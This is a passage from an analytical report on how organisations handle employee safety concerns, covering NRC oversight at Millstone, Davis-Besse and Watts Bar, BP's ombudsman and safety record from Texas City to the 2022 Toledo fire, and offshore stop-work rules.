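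More recent evidence comes from Starliner, a Boeing capsule that carried two astronauts to the space station in June 2024. Several thrusters failed as it approached. Boeing argued that the capsule could bring the crew home safely, but in August NASA sided with those who doubted this and decided to return it empty. The decision considerably harmed Boeing and disrupted NASA's schedule.

In February 2026 NASA released its investigation of the Starliner flight and retroactively put the flight in its most serious category of mishap. Challenger and Columbia are in the same category, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026). The investigators also described breakdowns in communication and unprofessional conduct (Republic World, *'Technical Difficulties Apparent'*, 2026). Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, warned in a letter published by NASASpaceflight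 (2026) that the decision-making and leadership behind the flight could erode the agency's safety culture.

These criticisms suggest that disagreement at NASA was still unpleasant two decades after Columbia. They are weaker evidence about the dissent procedure, because people can get angry whether they use it or avoid it.

### What the nuclear regulator expects and how a case proceeds

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a policy statement in May 1996 on a "safety-conscious work environment". It restated the standard that October in its *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* to the owner of the Millstone plant. Employees should be able to raise concerns without fear, and the company should review each concern promptly, prioritize it by its importance for safety, resolve it and tell the employee the outcome.

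The policy isn't binding, but a federal rule bans retaliation, and the NRC can fine companies that break that rule. The NRC can also find that a workplace is chilled without proving that anyone suffered retaliation, since people who expect punishment will keep quiet too. Its manual lists warning signs, such as managers who answer concerns slowly, insist on screening reports before staff submit them, or send staff to psychological counselling after they complain.

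Most plants handle difficult cases through an employee concerns programme. Callan (1998), then the NRC's senior staff official, described a typical process at Millstone in *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3*. A trained interviewer writes down the concern, and the employee confirms the account is accurate. Staff keep the employee's identity confidential without being asked. They first try to settle the matter informally, for example through the normal repair system or by mediating with a supervisor.

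If that fails, the staff classify the case by importance and propose a way to resolve it. An investigator then decides whether the evidence supports the concern, and keeps the employee informed. Millstone counted a case as "resolved" when the company had approved a plan to correct the problem, but "closed" it only when the work was complete. Without this distinction, a programme could report success while the defective equipment was still in service.

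### Millstone

The three-reactor Millstone plant in Waterford, Connecticut, already had an internal concerns programme in the early 1990s, and the programme received serious technical warnings. Records of an NRC investigation describe an engineer who worried about how the plant managed spent fuel, which stays hot long after it leaves the reactor. The engineer wrote to a manager that the company's answers were unsatisfactory. After a company task force failed to settle the matter, the engineer went to both the concerns programme and the NRC.

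In autumn 1995 the NRC investigated Unit 1 and found potential violations in its refuelling and in the cooling of its spent fuel pool. The company shut that reactor for refuelling in November, then shut the other two in early 1996 after finding faults in safety equipment. In June the NRC ruled that none of the reactors could restart without a vote of its commissioners.

The company had known for years that it treated dissenters badly. An internal group warned in 1991 of poor trust between employees and managers, and a contractor found in 1995 that the old culture persisted. In January 1996 another internal team concluded that the concerns programme was ineffective, that executives had not supported it, and that managers tended to punish people who raised problems. The NRC noted that employees had been sending it an average of 42 allegations a year, a sign that they did not trust the company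 to act.

The October 1996 order required the company to write a plan for handling concerns and preventing retaliation before it restarted any reactor. The company also had to pay for an independent overseer approved by the NRC. The overseer's staff could go anywhere on the site and had to report to the NRC and the company at the same time, so managers could not edit bad news before the NRC saw it. The oversight would continue until the NRC was satisfied that the underlying problem was gone.

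The NRC approved Little Harbor Consultants. To reduce any temptation to please the owner, the contract barred the firm from working for the owner again for 12 months after the oversight ended. According to *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (Travers, 1999), the owner later wanted to change this clause so that it could keep using Little Harbor as an auditor. Travers, who had succeeded Callan, did not object because he considered the firm's work suitably critical.

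The company rebuilt the programme and increased its full-time staff from three or four before the order to about 25 by April 1998. A panel of employees monitored the programme and had to approve the restart.

Retaliation nevertheless seemed to recur in summer 1997, while the NRC and the consultants were watching. The company disciplined people connected with its training department, which led to allegations of discrimination. It also took action against two contractors who worked on valves, then admitted this was inappropriate and reversed it. In response, managers set up a board to review reprimands, suspensions, demotions and dismissals before they took effect. The board asked whether each one might be retaliation, or might look like it to other workers. This was an improvement on legal remedies, which mostly come after a worker has been punished.

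The company had to meet four conditions for restart:

- employees were willing to raise concerns;
- managers resolved them effectively;
- the concerns programme dealt with those that managers had not settled; and
- managers could identify and repair departments where people were afraid to speak.

Little Harbor judged these conditions by grading 12 features of a good safety culture from red to green. It interviewed workers from every department, 239 in summer 1997 and 298 in February 1998. It also checked case files and investigated disputed punishments itself. By April 1998 it rated all four conditions acceptable. It reported that 88% of the people it contacted would use the programme again.

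Callan also gave these counts of concerns, which are more informative than most because they cover two channels.

| Period | Concerns raised with the company | Of these, substantiated so far | Allegations sent to the NRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 96 | 53 | 71 |
| 1997 | 199 | 109 | 74 |
| January and February 1998 | 47 | – | 10 |

Reports to the company doubled in 1997. Investigators substantiated 55% of reports in both 1996 and 1997, so the extra ones were not mostly trivial or mistaken. The number of allegations to the NRC hardly changed. The company received about 1.4 concerns for each allegation to the NRC in 1996, 2.7 in 1997 and 4.7 in early 1998.

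This is decent evidence that workers became more willing to use the internal channel. But some of the shift may reflect instructions rather than greater trust, because managers were urging staff to speak up and the NRC had told the overseer to steer people towards the company first. None of the figures measures how many hazards went unreported.

In June 1998 the commissioners authorised Unit 3 to restart, and it did so in July. They lifted the order early the next year, after seven months of what *Commissioner Diaz' Comments on SECY-99-010* (Diaz, 1999) called sustained performance. Unit 2 restarted in May 1999, but the company retired Unit 1. Little Harbor kept auditing and the NRC kept inspecting after the order ended.

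The follow-up is too short to show that the change lasted. Little Harbor observed that the company was spending an extraordinary amount on the work environment before restart. In 2021 the plant's later owner, Dominion, told a local newspaper, The Day, that it still had a concerns programme and that employees did not fear coming forward (*Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2021). This is weak evidence, because TVA managers would have offered similar assurances about Watts Bar in early 2016.

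### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining held back the high-pressure cooling water. If it had burst, the plant would have had to rely on its emergency cooling systems.

Davis-Besse had an ombudsman at the time. During a refuelling in 2000, staff recorded rust-coloured acid deposits on the reactor's lid in the ordinary problem-reporting system, but managers restarted the reactor without removing them all. It isn't clear whether anyone took the problem to the ombudsman, who could have helped by pursuing the report after managers neglected it.

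FirstEnergy, the owner, concluded that managers had focused on production and done the minimum that regulations required, which led people to accept equipment in poor condition. According to an article reproduced in Vote Smart's *Firstenergy Indictments*, its surveys suggested that employees had become reluctant to come forward because managers had stopped taking them seriously years before, not because they were afraid. The company had an obvious reason to prefer this explanation to one involving retaliation. If it is correct, promising confidentiality would not have solved the problem, because employees mainly expected that speaking up would change nothing.

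FirstEnergy replaced the ombudsman arrangement with a full employee concerns programme. Inspectors from the NRC (2004) called it a significant improvement and thought it handled individual cases well, but its staff did not look for trends across cases. This was worrying because the damage at the plant had developed over years, and several minor complaints about acid could point to a major leak.

The NRC required improvements in management before the plant could restart. In November 2003 an employee survey found that some important departments had become more negative since March, and the inspectors refused to close that item until they understood why. They returned in early 2004 and found that managers' efforts to improve communication had not been fully effective in some key recent situations. The NRC still allowed the plant to restart that March. By 2005, FirstEnergy was promising a campaign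 to remind employees what the concerns programme did, which suggests that awareness had faded quickly.

### Watts Bar

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, runs the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee. The plant's problems were exposed mainly through channels outside its management. In December 2015, someone complained to the NRC about the treatment of people who raised safety issues. In January 2016, the hotline of TVA's inspector general, who is independent of TVA's managers, received another complaint.

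The NRC (2016) announced in March that the operations department at Watts Bar had a chilled work environment. It also found that people outside the control room might have put undue pressure on licensed operators. The NRC had not identified any serious safety violations, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NRC Sets Nov. 2 Meeting on Watts Bar Work Environment* (2017). The NRC therefore found this failure of the warning system before any accident occurred.

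The TVA Office of the Inspector General hired nuclear consultants, who reviewed more than 400 interviews. Their account appears in its *Request for Final Action* (2017). One witness recalled an executive telling a planning meeting in 2015 that operators would no longer have a "pocket veto" (an informal power to stop work) and would have to follow the schedule. In another case, managers took a senior operator off shift after he raised an issue during a procedure. They cited a performance problem from more than three weeks earlier, but his colleagues saw the removal as retaliation.

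After receiving a confidential complaint about the operations department, the concerns programme hired two outside investigators in February 2016. They agreed with the operator's colleagues, but programme staff told them what they could include in their report and wrote the executive summary themselves. The summary described a "degraded work environment", a term with no meaning in the NRC's rules, instead of a chilled one.

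The programme had also lost the trust of supervisors and its own employees. When its staff interviewed 15 first-line supervisors, 12 said they did not see it as a place to take concerns. Eleven of the 12 preferred the inspector general, who was separate from the nuclear managers. Drawing on the inspector general's findings, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture* reports that three-quarters of the programme's own employees did not feel safe raising concerns.

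*Watts Bar Leads the Nation With Most Nuclear Plant Safety Complaints* (2016) reports that employees at the plant sent the NRC 54 concerns between 2012 and 2015, the second-highest total in the country. Surveys in 2009, 2011 and 2013 showed a steady decline in safety culture, and the last put Watts Bar in the bottom tenth of the industry. In 2015 TVA switched to a survey firm with no record in nuclear safety and cited the firm's results as evidence of improvement.

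The same organisational failure had already occurred at Browns Ferry, another TVA plant, where managers demoted a mechanic in 2008 who had raised a safety concern. The NRC issued an order in 2009 to prevent further retaliation. In March 2017 its inspectors found that TVA had not carried out all of that order at Watts Bar and had given the NRC inaccurate information about it.

TVA's managers accepted that a chilled environment existed and that they had helped create it. They also said that the consultants' account was out of date, and objected to their methods. The objection to the methods has some merit, because the interviews came from an investigation and not from a random sample of staff. But NRC inspectors independently reached similar conclusions, and in late 2016 they found weaknesses well beyond the operations department.

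Watts Bar employees also sent allegations to the NRC more often after TVA began its repairs, with 18 in the first eight months of 2016 and 16 in the last four. Even if the rise reflected greater confidence, employees were still taking their concerns outside the company. The NRC and TVA agreed to a new order in 2017 after mediation, and TVA was still reporting on its progress in October 2018, according to the Southeast Compact Commission's *Public Meeting Held re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant*.

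### What the power to keep a plant shut changed

Millstone provides the best evidence that this power matters. Managers there had received much the same diagnosis since 1991 and failed to act on it. Once they could not restart a reactor without fixing the concerns programme, they expanded it roughly sixfold in 18 months and began reviewing punishments before imposing them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) reports that repairs and lost revenue from the shutdown nearly bankrupted the owner, whereas the NRC's fine for the plant's safety problems, then a record, was $2.1 million.

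Other things changed at Millstone too, including most of the senior managers, so the threat of staying shut can't explain all of the improvement. Watts Bar is a useful comparison because the NRC let it keep running. TVA promised 51 corrective actions in its reply to the NRC's letter, but inspectors were still finding major problems a year later. This difference between the plants is what one would expect if the threat helped, but two plants are too few to establish the effect.

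NASA grounded the shuttle for more than two years after each disaster, but its own leaders decided when to resume flights. In 2005 they could go ahead with three of the board's 15 conditions unmet, and the task group could only report its findings. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, the NRC's inspectors could hold up a restart because of a disappointing staff survey.

A regulator also has to be willing to use its power. In 2001 NRC staff prepared an order to shut Davis-Besse by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks near the reactor lid. According to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, the NRC shelved the order and accepted a compromise after FirstEnergy resisted. The reactor, which already had the hole in its lid, ran until mid-February 2002.

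The threat of a shutdown can also encourage managers to hide problems. In October 2015 a team at Watts Bar was investigating failures in the plant's fire protection. One member later said that three site leaders had resisted naming safety culture as a cause because they feared the NRC would not license the plant's second reactor. The NRC granted the licence that October.

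## BP's ombudsman and advisory panel between Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

BP had three major accidents in the United States between 2005 and 2010: a refinery explosion in Texas, an oil spill in Alaska and a blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. After the explosion, a panel of outside experts reviewed the company's American refineries. After the spill, BP hired an ombudsman for its American workers. The ombudsman was still at work, and BP was supposed to be carrying out the panel's advice, when the blowout happened.

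### Texas City and Prudhoe Bay

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit after maintenance at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed into a drum that vented to the open air. The vapour ignited, killing 15 workers and injuring 180 other people, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), which compares the explosion with a later one.

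Managers had plenty of warning before the Texas City explosion. ProPublica's investigation *Furious Growth and Cost Cuts Led To BP Accidents Past and Present* (2010) quotes an internal BP report from the preceding months, which found that executives did not have major hazards under control and that cost-cutting had become critical. In 2002, BP had considered replacing the drum, a 1950s design, but held off to save $150,000.

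Workers in Alaska had been giving similar warnings. In early 2004 a mechanic at BP's oilfields there called Jeanne Pascal, a government environmental lawyer supervising the company after an earlier criminal conviction. He told her that pipelines were badly corroded and that BP was manipulating inspection reports. Between 35 and 40 workers eventually approached her. She made BP investigate, but its lawyers dismissed many of the claims, and federal agents told her they could not act until there was an accident or a crime.

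On 2 March 2006, a field operator at Prudhoe Bay found that about 212,000 gallons of oil had escaped through a dime-sized hole in a pipeline. BP had not sent a cleaning and measuring device through the pipeline for eight years, partly to save money. In August a second pipeline leaked, and BP shut the whole field as a precaution.

The Texas City explosion and the Alaskan spill had different technical causes but shared an organisational one. Managers had put off maintenance or replacement to meet budgets, although staff had told them about the danger. The spill shows that a year after the explosion, BP had not found the same pattern in another part of its business. It doesn't prove that BP ignored the lessons of Texas City, because the neglect in Alaska began in the 1990s.

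### What the Baker Panel could reach

The Chemical Safety Board urged BP in 2005 to appoint an independent panel. The panel, chaired by former US Secretary of State James Baker, reported in January 2007.

The panel examined safety management and culture at BP's five US refineries and found significant problems at all five, not just Texas City. Because it could compare sites and ranks, it noticed problems that a single worker could not. At the refinery near Toledo, Ohio, for example, senior managers typically said that production and savings did not come before process safety. Many middle and lower managers doubted this, and the hourly workers the panel interviewed widely believed that production came first. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board later recalled that the panel had blamed Toledo's weak safety culture largely on poor morale and a history of bad relations between managers and the unionised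 workforce.

The panel could only make recommendations. It asked BP to survey refinery staff anonymously and regularly, and to accept an independent monitor who would report to the directors for at least five years. BP appointed L. Duane Wilson, who had sat on the panel, as the monitor.

Neither the panel nor the monitor covered the Alaskan pipelines or offshore drilling. The panel told BP to use its findings to become an industry leader in process safety, and BP was free to apply them to drilling rigs. But no independent person was checking whether it applied them outside the refineries.

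BP became visibly more careful in some respects. ProPublica describes signs telling workers to hold handrails, a ban on running in icy conditions, and a rule that employees put small trays under parked trucks to catch dripping oil. Recorded injuries fell. Robert Bea, an engineering professor investigating the Gulf spill, thought BP had concentrated on slips and falls and neglected rare, catastrophic failures. The Baker Panel had criticised BP for much the same imbalance.

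The results were poor even at the refineries. Four more workers died in accidents at Texas City between 2005 and late 2010, and safety inspectors announced 745 further violations there and at Toledo. Inspectors were watching BP unusually closely by then, which partly explains the number of violations.

### Sporkin's office

In 2006 Bob Malone, the president of BP America, promised Congress an independent ombudsman. In September the company appointed Stanley Sporkin, a retired federal judge and former chief lawyer of the CIA. According to *BP gets an ombudsman*, Beard's report for the American radio programme Marketplace, Sporkin would have a staff of two and a 24-hour call centre for BP workers across the United States. The team later grew to as many as 12. Billie Garde, a lawyer who had represented oil industry whistleblowers for decades, became Sporkin's deputy.

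In an interview reproduced in *Stanley Sporkin Answers Questions About Ombuds* (2011), Sporkin said the office was needed because some employees would not take problems to their supervisors and went to outsiders instead. The outsiders often went straight to the authorities, and BP lost the chance to fix the problems promptly. This was broadly true of Alaska in 2004, but there BP had heard about the corrosion, and its lawyers had dismissed much of what the workers said.

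The ombudsman's office investigated complaints and could hire outsiders to help. By February 2007, Sporkin had assembled engineers and lawyers to examine a claim that a BP employee had put water into the Prudhoe Bay pipelines instead of an expensive anti-corrosion chemical, according to Petroleum News' *Former federal judge to investigate maintenance allegations against BP* (2007). Contractors' staff could also complain. A senior employee of Alyeska, the separate company that runs the Trans-Alaska pipeline, wrote to the office anonymously that the pipeline was at risk of a catastrophic spill. Alyeska hired two lawyers, who spent four months on the allegations. Truthout's *BP Executive Turned Alyeska Pipeline Into Deeply Distressed Company, Confidential Report Says* describes what they found.

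Sporkin could recommend a repair but could not order one. His office briefed complainants on the results but did not give them its reports. BP paid for the office under a contract that the company could decline to renew.

By February 2010, the office had registered 202 concerns, more than half of them from Alaska, according to a letter by Sporkin that the news site Truthout obtained and the New Zealand site Scoop reprinted. That total works out to about 60 a year. John Zinsser, a consultant who promotes the ombudsman profession, put the number at roughly 200 a year, probably mistaking the total for an annual rate, and suggested that BP's ombudsman programme might be the most expensive in the world per case.

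Zinsser also compared the ombudsman's office with Open Talk, BP's ordinary helpline. *Is the BP Disaster a Wake-up Call for the Ombuds Field?* (2010) summarises his figures: Open Talk took more than 1,000 cases in 2006 and 825 in 2009, while the ombudsman took 43 in his first year. The comparison favours Open Talk, which served BP's staff worldwide and dealt with all kinds of misconduct. A small caseload would also be reasonable for an office that sent engineers to inspect pipes.

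Sporkin wrote that the largest category of complaints was retaliation against contractors' staff. Many of the people who came to him had therefore already spoken up somewhere else and suffered for it.

### Acuren's inspectors

BP relied on the contractor Acuren to check its Alaskan pipes for corrosion. After the 2006 spill, Acuren hired Marty Anderson to oversee the inspections and later to audit them. In early 2007 he reported that some inspectors were not certified for the work and might not have been properly trained. According to emails and letters that ProPublica obtained, the problem affected at least 19 inspectors, who were responsible for more than 13,000 points along the pipes.

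BP and Acuren did not respond until Anderson went to the ombudsman, and even then they were slow, as BP later admitted in an internal memo. In October 2007, seven months after his first report, the head of BP's Alaskan business hired an independent auditor, who confirmed what Anderson had said. Acuren reinspected more than 10,000 points and transferred two senior executives.

This is the best-documented success of Sporkin's office. A warning that had stalled among a contractor's middle managers reached someone who could pay for an audit, and people measured the pipes again. This probably prevented fewer leaks than one would expect from the numbers, because Garde said that most of the inspectors were competent and that they had not been responsible for the sections that leaked in 2006. She was more troubled that BP had missed the problem when it vetted the contract. The company could not count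 on having someone like Marty Anderson at its other contractors.

Anderson then had trouble finding work. Garde told BP's chief lawyer that staff at both companies had retaliated against Anderson, sometimes openly. In January 2010 Pascal complained to BP that it had done nothing about this for two years. The ombudsman could document the retaliation but not reverse it, whereas managers at Millstone had to submit punishments to a review board before imposing them.

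Some of Acuren's workers lost faith in the office. In *Employees Say BP's Ombudsman's Office Neglected Their Safety, Retaliation Concerns*, a Truthout article, Leopold quotes several who said their cases had gone unanswered for months. They also claimed a spreadsheet of complaints, including some names, had reached Acuren's managers. The office told staff it protected confidential identities at every step, and people close to it said an internal inquiry had found no merit in the accusation. BP said every concern had been or would be investigated.

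Truthout was openly hostile to BP, and most of the accusers were anonymous, so their claims need caution. Paul Flaherty's objection is more credible because he had handled confidential complaints from BP's Alaskan workers since 2002 and had worked closely with the ombudsman. He ended that work in August 2010, writing that such programmes need "complete independence to protect worker identities and mutual trust". Workers who believe that managers have their names will stop calling, whether or not anyone leaked the spreadsheet.

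In the same article, Leopold disputes a success the office had claimed. In his letter, Sporkin credited his staff with getting a corroded high-pressure gas line cleaned after a worker contacted them in summer 2008. Leopold traced the complaint to an Acuren employee who had first raised it in 2005 and whom the company had fired in 2007. If he is right, the office helped get the line cleaned, but about three years after the first warning.

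### The Atlantis drawings

Atlantis is a BP production platform that floats in more than 7,000 feet of water in the Gulf of Mexico. Most of its important equipment is on the seabed, where operators can't inspect it in person, so they depend on accurate drawings. The project had produced over 13,000 documents and drawings, and BP kept them badly, according to BOEMRE (2011), the federal offshore regulator at the time.

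The first warning came from a manager, Barry Duff, who was leaving his post on the project. In August 2008 he warned his supervisors by email that giving the platform's operators the remaining documents before someone had put them in order "could lead to catastrophic Operator errors". A contractor, Kenneth Abbott, replaced him.

Abbott's contract ended after six months. In early 2009 he complained to the ombudsman that BP had broken the contract and dismissed him for defending a colleague. In March he added that Atlantis was operating without certain drawings showing its equipment as built. He sued BP the following month.

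The BP Office of the Ombudsman (2010) sent its findings by letter on 13 April 2010, more than a year after Abbott had raised concerns about the drawings. It rejected his claims about his dismissal but confirmed that the project had not followed its own plan for documents. Other people had raised the same concern before, during and after his time there. The office had not fully audited the drawings. It had made several recommendations, the clearest of which was about telling contractors how long their appointments would last, but BP had not yet told the office what had been done about them.

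BP's remedy was mostly to change its plan to match what staff were already doing. It had originally planned to hand over a complete set of documents after the platform started up, but in April 2009 a BP document formally replaced this with handing over each document once it was finished. The change was arguably reasonable, because BP was still adding wells and the drawings kept changing. A separate team also reorganised the files, and BOEMRE found them much improved by 2010. The ombudsman's letter acknowledged that Abbott's complaint had not changed the timetable for any of this.

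BP (2010) said its own investigation had found his claims to be without substance and that the operators had all the accurate drawings they needed. BOEMRE's investigators interviewed 29 people and analysed more than 3,400 drawings and related documents. ISHN's *No serious safety risk on BP's Atlantis platform, says BOEMRE* reported that they agreed BP had organised and labelled its drawings badly but found no evidence that this had created specific unsafe conditions. A BOEMRE engineer called the inquiry flawed and incomplete, but the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General investigated this allegation and did not substantiate it.

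The ombudsman had established that BP was breaking its own rules, but his findings did not speed up the repair or settle whether the platform was dangerous. Someone with technical staff and legal authority had to examine the drawings to determine that.

### Deepwater Horizon and the failed pressure test

On 20 April 2010, a week after the ombudsman's letter to Abbott, oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well off Louisiana. They exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 people, and more than four million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico. Transocean, a drilling contractor, owned the rig and employed most of the crew. BP had designed the well and kept its own supervisors on board.

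Everyone on the Deepwater Horizon already had the authority to stop work. Transocean's rules required any worker who saw a danger to do so, and BP had a similar policy.

The crew may have been somewhat reluctant to use it. In March 2010 the consultancy Lloyd's Register surveyed Transocean staff ashore and on four rigs, including Deepwater Horizon. The consultants considered Deepwater Horizon relatively strong in many aspects of safety management, but 46% of the crew surveyed thought that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. This figure measures what respondents believed about their colleagues, and they may have acted differently themselves. The consultants also warned that front-line crews probably thought they understood all the hazards around them when they did not.

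The second finding looks more relevant to what happened on 20 April. That afternoon and evening the crew ran a negative pressure test, which checks whether the cement at the bottom of a well is keeping oil and gas out. The crew reduces the pressure inside the well, and if the cement is sound, the pressure stays down and nothing flows.

During a pressure test on Deepwater Horizon, the crew bled off the pressure in the drill pipe several times, but it kept returning, eventually to about 1,400 pounds per square inch. One of the rig's senior drillers explained this as a "bladder effect", in which heavy drilling mud higher up was pressing on the fluid below. BP's supervisors then had the crew repeat the test on a narrower pipe. Nothing flowed from it, so they decided that the well had passed, although the drill pipe still showed 1,400 pounds. Both pipes led to the same space, so their readings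 should have agreed. The crew then replaced heavy mud with seawater, which removed the weight holding the oil and gas down. The well blew out less than two hours after the supervisors accepted the test.

The men discussed the abnormal reading openly and at length, and some had doubts, but they settled on an explanation that allowed the job to continue. Neither company had given them a standard written procedure for carrying out the test and interpreting the result, and they accepted the figures without asking engineers on shore to help make sense of them. Their authority to stop work was of little use because they did not recognise the danger. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama appointed, found missed warning signals, failure to share information and too little appreciation of the risks throughout the accident.

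Fear may still have played some part. The well was already far behind schedule and over budget, and a worker who half-suspects a problem is more likely to keep asking questions if he is sure that nobody will hold the delay against him. It is impossible to tell from accounts of the conversation how much worry about delay influenced anyone.

### Whether the ombudsman failed

Some critics directly linked the disaster to Sporkin's office. Zinsser was troubled by the implication that a properly structured ombudsman, respected by executives, could have averted it, and he pointed to Abbott's complaint about Atlantis. But Atlantis was a different installation with a different problem, and nothing in the complaint would have led an investigator to the cement at Macondo.

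The ombudsman's office was also badly placed to learn about problems at the Deepwater Horizon well, since more than half its cases came from Alaska. In a February 2010 letter that OpEdNews quoted, Sporkin mentioned concerns at two offshore platforms. The men who misread the pressure test had a few hours to interpret it correctly, and an ombudsman in Washington could not have helped them in that time.

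This defence is only partly convincing. The office took complaints from contractors and had handled at least one from BP's Gulf business, so a Transocean worker or a BP engineer could have called. The Macondo well had also been difficult for months before the blowout. Three days before it, BP's team leader for the well emailed his manager that constant last-minute changes were causing chaos and that the operation would not succeed if they continued. An ombudsman ought to hear about slow, organisational hazards like this.

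It probably would not have helped if he had. Anderson waited seven months for an audit, and Abbott waited more than a year for a written answer. At either pace, an inquiry into the management of the Macondo well would have finished long after the explosion. To be useful, the office would have needed the power to pause work during an inquiry and staff who knew drilling.

Alaska is a fairer test of the ombudsman, because workers there knew about his office and used it. The re-inspection of the Acuren sites was a real improvement. But in November 2009 ice split a pipeline at the Lisburne plant, spilling nearly 46,000 gallons of oil and contaminated water. ProPublica reported that workers had warned BP months earlier that problems at Lisburne were making such an accident more likely. The technical cause differed from that of the 2006 spill, but managers had again failed to act on warnings about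 ageing pipelines, three years after BP created the ombudsman's office to prevent such failures. It isn't known whether any of those workers had told Sporkin.

BP had meanwhile weakened another channel. Under a settlement with the government after BP's earlier conviction, the safety director of its Alaskan business reported directly to the president of that business. After Tony Hayward became chief executive in 2007, BP moved the post several levels down, into a group that also balanced maintenance against the budget. BP said this clarified responsibility and put more emphasis on safety. Pascal demanded that BP reverse the change, but the company refused.

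She could have sought to ban BP from federal contracts, the closest equivalent in BP's case to the nuclear regulator's power to keep a plant shut. But BP supplied nearly 12% of the US military's fuel, and she spent years trying to negotiate a settlement instead. During that time BP, unlike Millstone's owner, could keep producing. She retired in March 2010 without a signed agreement.

### The end of the office

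By 2010 BP was considering whether to do without Sporkin. CNN's *BP plans to get rid of safety watchdog, sources say* (Griffin and Fitzpatrick, 2010) reported that the company had been trying to close his office, citing people close to it and a leading congressman. Pascal told Leopold that BP's main aim in her negotiations that February had been to replace the office with one of its own employees. A BP spokesman, however, told the Associated Press that the company might bring the programme in-house but had not decided (*BP considers ending whistleblower program*).

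BP had already extended the contract twice, and it was due to run out in June 2011. The office was apparently still open that August, and it is unclear exactly when it closed. The claim that BP wanted to get rid of an awkward critic rests mostly on the accounts of people who had quarrelled with the company.

An in-house replacement would not necessarily have been worse, since Millstone's own concerns programme had improved while a regulator was monitoring it. Sporkin's office was also less independent than it looked. It was outside BP's chain of command, but BP chose the ombudsman, paid him and decided every year or two whether to keep him. At Millstone, the regulator had to approve the overseer.

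### Toledo, 2022

On 20 September 2022, a fire at the Toledo refinery, whose safety culture the Baker Panel had called weak, killed two brothers who worked there, Ben and Max Morrissey. BP still operated the refinery, in a joint venture with the Canadian company Husky. The fire was the largest fatal accident at a BP-operated refinery since Texas City.

That morning, an outside operator had seen pipes shaking in a unit that processed naphtha, a highly flammable liquid. He radioed several times within two minutes that something was going to break and that somebody needed to make a decision. About 25 minutes later, a small pipe broke off and naphtha leaked. The refinery shut that unit down but kept others running, and the disruption spread.

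By the evening, the control room had received 3,712 alarms in 12 hours. An operator opened a valve to relieve an overfull vessel, which sent naphtha into a tower set up to handle only vapour. The tower overflowed into a drum that normally held fuel gas. The brothers went out to drain the drum, a routine job, and released naphtha onto the ground. They may have believed the liquid was a mostly harmless mixture of water and chemicals. The naphtha vapour caught fire at about 6:46 p.m.

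Everyone at Toledo had the right to stop unsafe work, and under the written procedure it was also a responsibility. Some operating procedures gave qualified operators full authority to shut down their unit. Several operators told investigators they felt able to use these powers, and some had done so before. The United Steelworkers represented about 355 of the refinery's 588 employees, giving them the union backing that supporters of stop-work rights consider essential.

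Nobody used the authority in time. A control room operator thought it was a "normal upset" that the team could control. The shift's refinery coordinator ordered a shutdown when he heard that liquid had reached the furnaces, but the drum was already overflowing.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board listed the failure to shut down, through stop-work authority or otherwise, as a contributing factor in the fire, but it warned companies against relying on that authority. Stopping work is a last resort that requires one person to disagree with a group during an emergency, with too little time and too much information. The board wanted equipment that would have closed the valve automatically when the tower was too full. Engineers had identified such a device when they designed the unit in 2016 but had apparently dropped it as unnecessary.

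BP had an even clearer chance to prevent the fire. In November 2019, an operator opened the same valve and naphtha overflowed from the same tower into the same drum, but that time operators reduced the flow before the liquid reached the furnaces. Staff wrote up the incident, including the odd readings from one of the drum's gauges. The investigators traced the upset to a blockage elsewhere and recommended only measures against the blockage. The fire was a technical recurrence in the strictest sense, and silence played no part in it, since workers had reported the earlier overflow and the company had investigated it but repaired the wrong thing.

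The board also compared Toledo with Texas City:

| | Texas City, 2005 | Toledo, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What overflowed | A tower, into a drum that vented to the air | A tower, into a fuel gas drum that workers then drained onto the ground |
| Misleading gauge | The tower's, calibrated for the wrong liquid | One of the drum's, calibrated for the wrong liquid |
| Automatic device to prevent overfilling | None | None |
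| Procedure | Operators overfilled the tower by informal habit | No approved procedure for draining an overfull drum |
| Handover between shifts | Poorly documented | One operator's log missing |

These similarities are specific, and BP had time to learn from the first accident. In December 2005, nine months after Texas City, it overfilled another tower at its refinery in Whiting, Indiana, and flames shot out of two furnaces. In response to Texas City, ExxonMobil checked about 500 of its own vessels for the same danger and found that 30% needed some extra protection. BP also had written guidance on overfilling, and the Toledo refinery had studied the risk repeatedly, but the refinery still relied on operators responding to alarms.

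The Baker Panel had asked BP to survey safety culture at each refinery regularly. After the Toledo fire, BP told investigators that it was unaware of any such assessment at that refinery since the panel's report 15 years earlier.

By the time the U.S. Chemical Safety Board published its findings, BP had sold its share of the refinery. The board recommended that the new owner, Ohio Refining Company, install automatic protection against overfilling and adopt a clear stop-work policy with detailed procedures and regular training. The company has since written a stop-work procedure with help from the union and trained employees and contractors to use it, according to the board's *Board Action Report*. The procedure's examples of when to consider stopping work include abnormal situations like the one in 2022.

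## Stop-work authority as policy and regulation after 2010

Everyone on Deepwater Horizon had the authority to stop work in 2010, but this did not prevent the blowout. The US government then required offshore companies to give workers this authority, and California did something similar for its oil refineries. At some plants, unions have also negotiated how work restarts after it is stopped.

### The offshore rule of 2013

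The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the federal offshore regulator, added stop-work authority to its safety management rules in April 2013 and gave companies until June 2014 to comply. Anyone may halt an imminently dangerous job, but only the person with ultimate work authority may restart it. Operators must make sure everyone knows who that person is at all times, including when responsibility changes hands. When a drilling rig works alongside a platform on the same operation, one person must have authority over both.

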